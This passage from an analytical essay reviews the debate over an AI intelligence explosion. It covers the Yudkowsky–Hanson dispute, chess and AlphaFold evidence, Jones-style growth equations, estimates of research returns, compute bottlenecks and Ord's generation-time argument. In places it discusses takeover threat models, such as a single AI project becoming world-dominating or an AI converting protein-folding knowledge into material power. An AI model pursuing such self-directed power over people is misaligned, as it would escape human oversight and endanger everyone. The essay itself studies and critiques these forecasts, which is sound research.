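His evidence on quality comes from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and, by Yudkowsky's figures, did 11.8 billion operations a second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program on an ordinary desktop chip, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. A 500-point gap means that the stronger player should score about 95%. However, the operation counts are not comparable, because the 2.4 billion is the desktop chip's clock speed, and each of its four cores can do several operations per tick. Deep Blue's figure also leaves out the hundreds of special-purpose chess chips that did most of its searching. Better software clearly explains much of Rybka's lead, but these figures are not evidence that it reached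 its higher rating with a fifth of the computing power.

Human programmers also made all of those improvements, so the chess record isn't direct evidence about a program that improves itself. Better hardware may have contributed to the improvements too. In the passage Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson cites work by Katja Grace for the claim that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. If programmers find better algorithms partly because faster machines let them test more ideas, an AI with a fixed stock of chips could run short of improvements sooner than the chess record suggests.

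Yudkowsky's main example of the effect of adding more brains is a 1999 internet chess game between Kasparov and "The World". More than fifty thousand people took part at some point, with about five thousand voting on a typical move and several strong young players advising them. Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky counts roughly 10^18 synapses on the losing side against 10^14 on the winning one, and concludes that combining human brains is an inefficient way to add intelligence. But he admits in a footnote that the evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov was apparently reading the World's discussion forum during the game, while the World had no access to his thoughts. The World still played far better than any of its members would have alone, so the game also shows that adding people helps.

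Yudkowsky sees the same problem in science, where he thinks progress has stayed about constant despite ever more scientists. One explanation is that discoveries depend on earlier ones, so people cannot make them all at once. Another is that the remaining problems are harder. If either is right, he says, AIs expanding onto more hardware would scale little better than human scientists do. He prefers to blame human institutions, which need not hold AIs back, but he concedes that the sociology of science is not his field. Without better evidence for that explanation, the slow pace of science is at least as much a problem for his view as for Hanson's.

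The returns on faster thinking depend on how long the thinker has to wait for the outside world. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories shut down overnight, which they would not do if equipment were the bottleneck. This is a good point about present-day laboratories, but it shows less about researchers running a thousand times faster, who would soon have every instrument in constant use. Yudkowsky also accepts that new instruments take longer to build than new code takes to write.

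Yudkowsky estimates the raw computing power of all human brains at around 10^26 operations a second, then argues that very little of it goes into any one scientific problem. Most people are not scientists, scientists sleep, and each has to spend years learning what others already know. Given these deductions, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking as humanity devotes to the relevant problems. This is a hunch, because he does not estimate the size of any of the larger deductions, but much of his confidence in a hard takeoff depends on it.

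### One project or the whole economy

Even if knowledge brings increasing returns, the most advanced country doesn't pull ever further ahead, because know-how spreads across borders. Yudkowsky puts China's growth at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, and attributes the difference to China's ability to import what others have already worked out. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, and fell further behind. Whether an intelligence explosion stays within one project depends in part on whether AI improvements spread to other projects.

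Yudkowsky expected the gains from AI self-improvement to stay with the project that made them, mainly because he expected the returns to be enormous. If a discovery leads to superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else will make the same discovery in time. With less extreme returns, a seven-day lead might still grow into an unbridgeable one. His view on locality therefore depends on the size of the returns, which his project was supposed to estimate. But he was more open to the opposite view than his reputation suggests. He said that Hanson's arguments had moved him significantly, along with the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

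Hanson does not seem to have answered the 2013 report point by point. He commented on a draft, but his debate volume with Yudkowsky ends with the report. His 2012 response to an article by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, makes a different point, that faster change of any kind worsens conflicts of values between generations, whether or not the descendants are machines. In a 2014 post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*, he accepted that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he could not accept that one small project might go from weak to world-dominating within weeks.

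The 2016 passage from *The Age of Em* is the closest Hanson came to a reply. He compares the lone-project scenario to a comic-book villain's plot and lists fifteen reasons to doubt it, giving each about a line. One is that high-level design had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research. When a commenter complained that the works cited gave a much weaker picture than Hanson's assertions, Muehlhauser wrote that he definitely agreed.

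Hanson explains himself better in the conversation with Open Philanthropy, where he applies his earlier point about large systems to the brain, which he thinks consists of many different modules. Google's advances in software, for example, gave it a great advantage in its own industry, but not over every other firm in the world. He also argues that rivals can usually copy an innovation or trade for its benefits, as they did with farming and industry. So an AI that still needed to trade would find it hard to gain a decisive lead.

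AI abilities turned out to be more general than Hanson expected. A single method, training a large neural network on a great deal of text, produced systems that translate, write code and answer questions across most fields, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every ability needs its own module. But several companies in more than one country soon had such systems, so leads over rivals were shorter than Yudkowsky expected.

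Thorstad, the critic of Chalmers's argument, disputes the size of the returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that ideas become harder to find, and cites an estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's assumption, in his argument about Moore's law, that a constant effort produced the trend. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion, because the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly a millionfold over the same period. A research workforce that grew in step with the chips it ran on would easily outpace an eighteenfold rise in difficulty, provided that more computing power led to more useful research. Thorstad also doubts that it would, and he has better grounds for that doubt.

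### Computing power and protein folding

Yudkowsky thought it "entirely pointless" to predict when AI would arrive by extending Moore's law, since every improvement in algorithms changes how much computing power AI would need.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training uses more computing power. The error varies as computing power raised to about −0.05, so ten times the power cuts it by about 11%. This trend does not give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows how low the error has to go before a model can do AI research, and better algorithms shift the curve. Yudkowsky made much the same objection again in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), about forecasts that start from the brain's computing power, and he has a good case that they cannot date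 human-level AI.

Yudkowsky's broader picture of progress was less accurate. He had concluded from human evolution that greater intelligence does not require exponentially more computing power, and he expected software to matter most. Instead, leading language models improved while developers increased the computing power for training four- or fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 2013 report does mention that someone with money might apply unprecedented computing power to algorithms that scale, and that hardware alone might push k above 1, as extra bricks did in the Chicago pile. But Yudkowsky saw very little way to estimate how likely this was, and he says little more about the approach that AI developers later took.

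The scaling law does not determine the value of k. Ten times the computing power reduces error by 11%, which seems to support the intelligence fizzle, but small reductions in error have accompanied large changes in what models can do.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI turns its thinking into material power by solving protein folding. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of about two thirds of the test proteins in the field's regular competition roughly as accurately as experiments measure them. Human engineers had built it for this one task, and no takeoff followed.

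That shows that predicting protein structures is no sign of general intelligence, and that several hard steps lie between knowing a protein's shape and building a factory out of proteins. It does not refute the scenario, in which a far more general AI does the work and then exploits the result. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky treats AlphaFold as a vindication. He writes that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that one hears this less now. He is right about that, but the critics' question concerned only the first step, and AlphaFold provides much less evidence about the remaining ones.

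AlphaFold also bears on the dispute over locality, by a test that Yudkowsky suggested. In his picture of a global takeoff, nobody can solve 90% of protein structure prediction before somebody else can solve 88%. DeepMind's lead in the 2020 competition was much larger than that. But by the following summer, a University of Washington group had used ideas from DeepMind's public presentation to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate, and DeepMind had released its own code.

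## Takeoff models from 2013 to 2026

### Early data and Bostrom's formula

Yudkowsky's call for research produced its first result within months. Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI who had helped him research the report, gathered records of how quickly programmers had improved existing software. In *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI said it wanted the data for intelligence explosion microeconomics and that Hanson had seen a draft through the private mailing list.

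Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that better algorithms brought gains 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, perhaps half of that from hardware. Some programs for scheduling and similar optimization problems doubled in speed every year. Progress was mostly smooth on a scale of years, which is weak evidence against the idea that one lucky insight puts a project far ahead.

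But Grace could measure outputs much more easily than the effort behind them, and a growth curve in Yudkowsky's sense needs both. She also warned that some of these problems had attracted attention because progress on them was fast. The research group AI Impacts later noted that the findings stop in 2013, before much of the rapid progress in machine learning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using a simple formula:

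rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* defines optimization power as the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve. If an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that recalcitrance might also rise in proportion to intelligence, for example because the easy improvements come first. The two effects would then cancel, and intelligence would grow only linearly.

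Benthall also argued that a mind can at best make perfect use of its data, so an AI that only rewrites its own algorithms must eventually run out of improvements. His argument establishes that there is a limit, but not how far present systems are from it. Neither he nor Bostrom measured recalcitrance.

### The equation from growth economics

Economists already had a way to measure something very similar. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology, and most later takeoff models adapt its central equation:

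dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which in these models usually means the efficiency of AI software. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only about 52%, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, with a constant number of researchers, a fourfold rise in A halves its percentage growth rate.

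If AI does all the research, labour depends on the technology itself. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C·A, where C is the available computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this again has the form dA/dt = A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ > β, which is when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips.

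If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the next one takes half as long as the first did when r is 1.2, and twice as long when r is 0.8, so a modest difference in r has a small effect at first that grows with each doubling.

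This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from his first step. When λ = 1, technology grows roughly as cumulative research raised to the power r, so the powers of 2/3 and 2 in the Moore's law table are values of r. The formula with constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1, and Benthall's alternative to r = 1/2. Researchers can therefore state the disagreement in terms of the value of r and look for evidence about it.

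The meaning of r varies between papers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, so r is 1.1 in the first example rather than 1.2. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but values of r under one are not comparable with values under the other.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Much of the later work relies on *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who worked at the research group Epoch AI. The paper compares improvements in software efficiency with a measure of research effort in five fields.

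| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | Tests of new versions per day | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logical satisfiability (SAT) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

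Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of efficiency. Its estimate is just below the threshold, but the range, calculated from a standard error of 0.15, includes values above it. However, the chess data measure effort by the number of tests that computers ran, which is weak evidence about the returns to thinking.

The other four estimates each rest on a single average rate of progress, and Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. The SAT figure is especially fragile. Another paper had found software at least as important as hardware, so they assumed that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years. In the solver competitions that Grace examined, performance rose by only 5 to 15% a year. Dividing those rates by the same growth in the number of authors would give an r of roughly 0.6 to 1.7. Her competitions cover a shorter period, but the comparison shows that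 the choice of data can easily move the estimate across the threshold.

Several later models use these estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default value of 1.25 from this work, with roughly tenfold uncertainty in the underlying parameter. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and find that efficiency has probably grown faster, which implies an r above 1. Dividing the first growth rate by the second is a reasonable first check, but for Stockfish it gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

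Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went further and simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research at a company whose stock of chips stays fixed. They varied three quantities: the initial speed-up in software progress (a factor of 2 to 32), the initial returns to research, r (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2), and how much software can improve before it reaches a ceiling (6 to 16 factors of ten). In their simulation, r falls towards zero as software approaches that ceiling.

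Their simulations draw these values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so one can check how much of the result comes from the feedback loop. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so fitting three years of total progress into one year takes six years' worth of software progress. An initial speed-up of six would achieve this without further acceleration. The last column below gives the chances if the initial speed-up stayed constant and only the ceiling still applied.

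| Total AI progress, at the recent pace | Time it takes | Davidson and Houlden's estimate | With a constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | Up to 1 year | About 60% | About 60% |
| At least 10 years | Up to 1 year | About 20% | About 8% |
| At least 3 years | Up to 4 months | About 40% | About 21% |
| At least 10 years | Up to 4 months | About 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop strongly affects the extreme outcomes but hardly affects the first one, which Davidson and Houlden make their headline result. Their estimate of a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump also depends on where the range for r starts and ends. If the range started at 0.2 rather than 0.4, that chance would be about 44%. They acknowledge this kind of weakness and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

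For the takeoff forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI, then adjusted for AI speeding up the work. Their median was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more to superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 20%, though comparing the two forecasts requires a series of rough guesses. The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the *AI 2027* forecast in December 2025, treats research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, as a separate factor.

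### Experiments and scarce chips

AIs doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments they can run. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research input is proportional to L^α C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is computing power. If α is one half, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research input, and adding more labour always helps. They define r as λα/β to allow for this, so with the same α, r in the earlier example with λ/β = 1.2 would be 0.6 and there would be no explosion. Their median of 1.2 already includes corrections for scarce chips and for AIs becoming smarter, but both involve a good deal of judgement.

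The problem is worse if labour can't replace experiments so easily. Suppose research input is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, and the two start out equal. Even infinite labour would then only double research input. This objection is much stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find, because it limits what any number of researchers can do.

The best-known attempt to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and its two models gave opposite answers. Substitution is quite easy in the basic model, but in the one that accounts for the growing size of the leading AI systems, labour and computing power are each of little use without the other.

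Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, larger experiments use up much of the compute saved. Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimates above, and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several factors of ten. Giving a far larger or better research workforce a fixed stock of chips and measuring how much faster research goes would settle this, but nobody has yet done it.

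### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI has to design, train and deploy a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

The equation dA/dt = A² shows the difference. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead rises by A² only once per unit, when a new generation arrives, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes ten trillion after six rounds. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount.

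A blow-up therefore needs infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord proves that it happens exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and ability grows without bound. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total is finite, and even a gain of one unit per round produces a blow-up. The speed explosion in Chalmers works because faster chips halve the length of each round in this way. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total is infinite, and no gain per round is large enough to produce a blow-up.

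This part of the result also avoids Chalmers's problem of choosing a scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. However, no finite record of growth can confirm that a blow-up is coming. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but a quantity that continues that pattern never becomes infinite at any date.

Ord's main idea already appears in Yudkowsky's report, in the example of a nuclear pile where delayed neutrons set the pace of the reaction. Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from nuclear chain reactions. He adds a precise account of what happens when the loop keeps getting shorter, which did not happen in the pile.

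He thinks generation times will eventually reach a minimum. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. If each generation still brings a fixed percentage gain once generation times stop shrinking, growth becomes a fast exponential and later levels off.

That makes a literal singularity unlikely, but it does little to rule out a hard takeoff. A system that doubled its ability every week, without ever speeding up, would improve more than a quadrillionfold in a year if nothing else stopped it. For people trying to respond, the minimum generation time matters far more than whether the curve would eventually reach infinity. Ord's suggestion that AI companies report their generation times is therefore useful.

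### Measuring the feedback loop

AI already does some of the work of AI research. Ord gives examples, which he calls minor, of AI systems finding better algorithms for training neural networks and multiplying matrices, helping to write the code for new systems, and running experiments to improve them. These examples show that the feedback loop exists but don't measure its strength.

Even a large measured speed-up in AI progress would not be enough to determine whether r is above 1. A company that hands more of its research to AI will speed up for a while even if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Estimating the returns requires knowing how the pace changes from one generation to the next, and how much computing power and human effort changed along with it.

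The choice of measure matters too. A widely used one is the time horizon, published by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster, but Ord compares them to how long a machine runs between failures. AI systems with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, but they could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Fast growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

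### Comparison with Yudkowsky's three steps

Judged by the steps in the 2013 report, these works each do a part of the job.

| Work | What it does towards the three steps | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | Supplies historical data for all three | The effort behind each improvement |
| Bostrom's formula | First step, without numbers | A measure of recalcitrance |
| Erdil and colleagues | Part of the third: start with a broad prior for λ and β and update it on history | Curves outside Jones's family |
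| Davidson and Houlden | An outline of the third: sample many possible curves and count the outcomes | Growth in computing power, and breaks from recent trends |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | First step, for its authors' own position | Most of the historical evidence on returns |
| Ord | Part of the second: sort growth curves by the outcomes they produce | Historical evidence |

None of these works puts Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions into one model and lists which observations count against each. Their links to the 2013 report are also fairly loose. Grace cites it as part of her motivation. Davidson and Houlden cite it as earlier work and contrast its evidence from evolution, chess and economic growth with their own evidence from recent machine learning. Their equations derive from Jones's work.

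The largest gap is that A measures efficiency in most of the models, so progress means more AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips. Yudkowsky ranked extra minds last and asked what smarter minds could do. Ord says that this kind of model describes a "labour explosion" and that no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming smarter. That is fair if the rest of the model is right, but a model that leaves out scarce chips or slow training can still overestimate growth.

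Davidson and Houlden try to fill the gap with a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He suggests that a millionfold increase in effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) might produce a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Yudkowsky most wanted to know about the gain in capability, which is the part of the guess with the least evidence.

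Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives Yudkowsky's report more credit than it deserves by saying that it formalized the idea of an intelligence explosion. The report turned Good's claim into a quantitative question and described how one might answer it, but Solomonoff had written down equations for a related process in 1985, and the equation researchers now use came from an economist studying ordinary growth.
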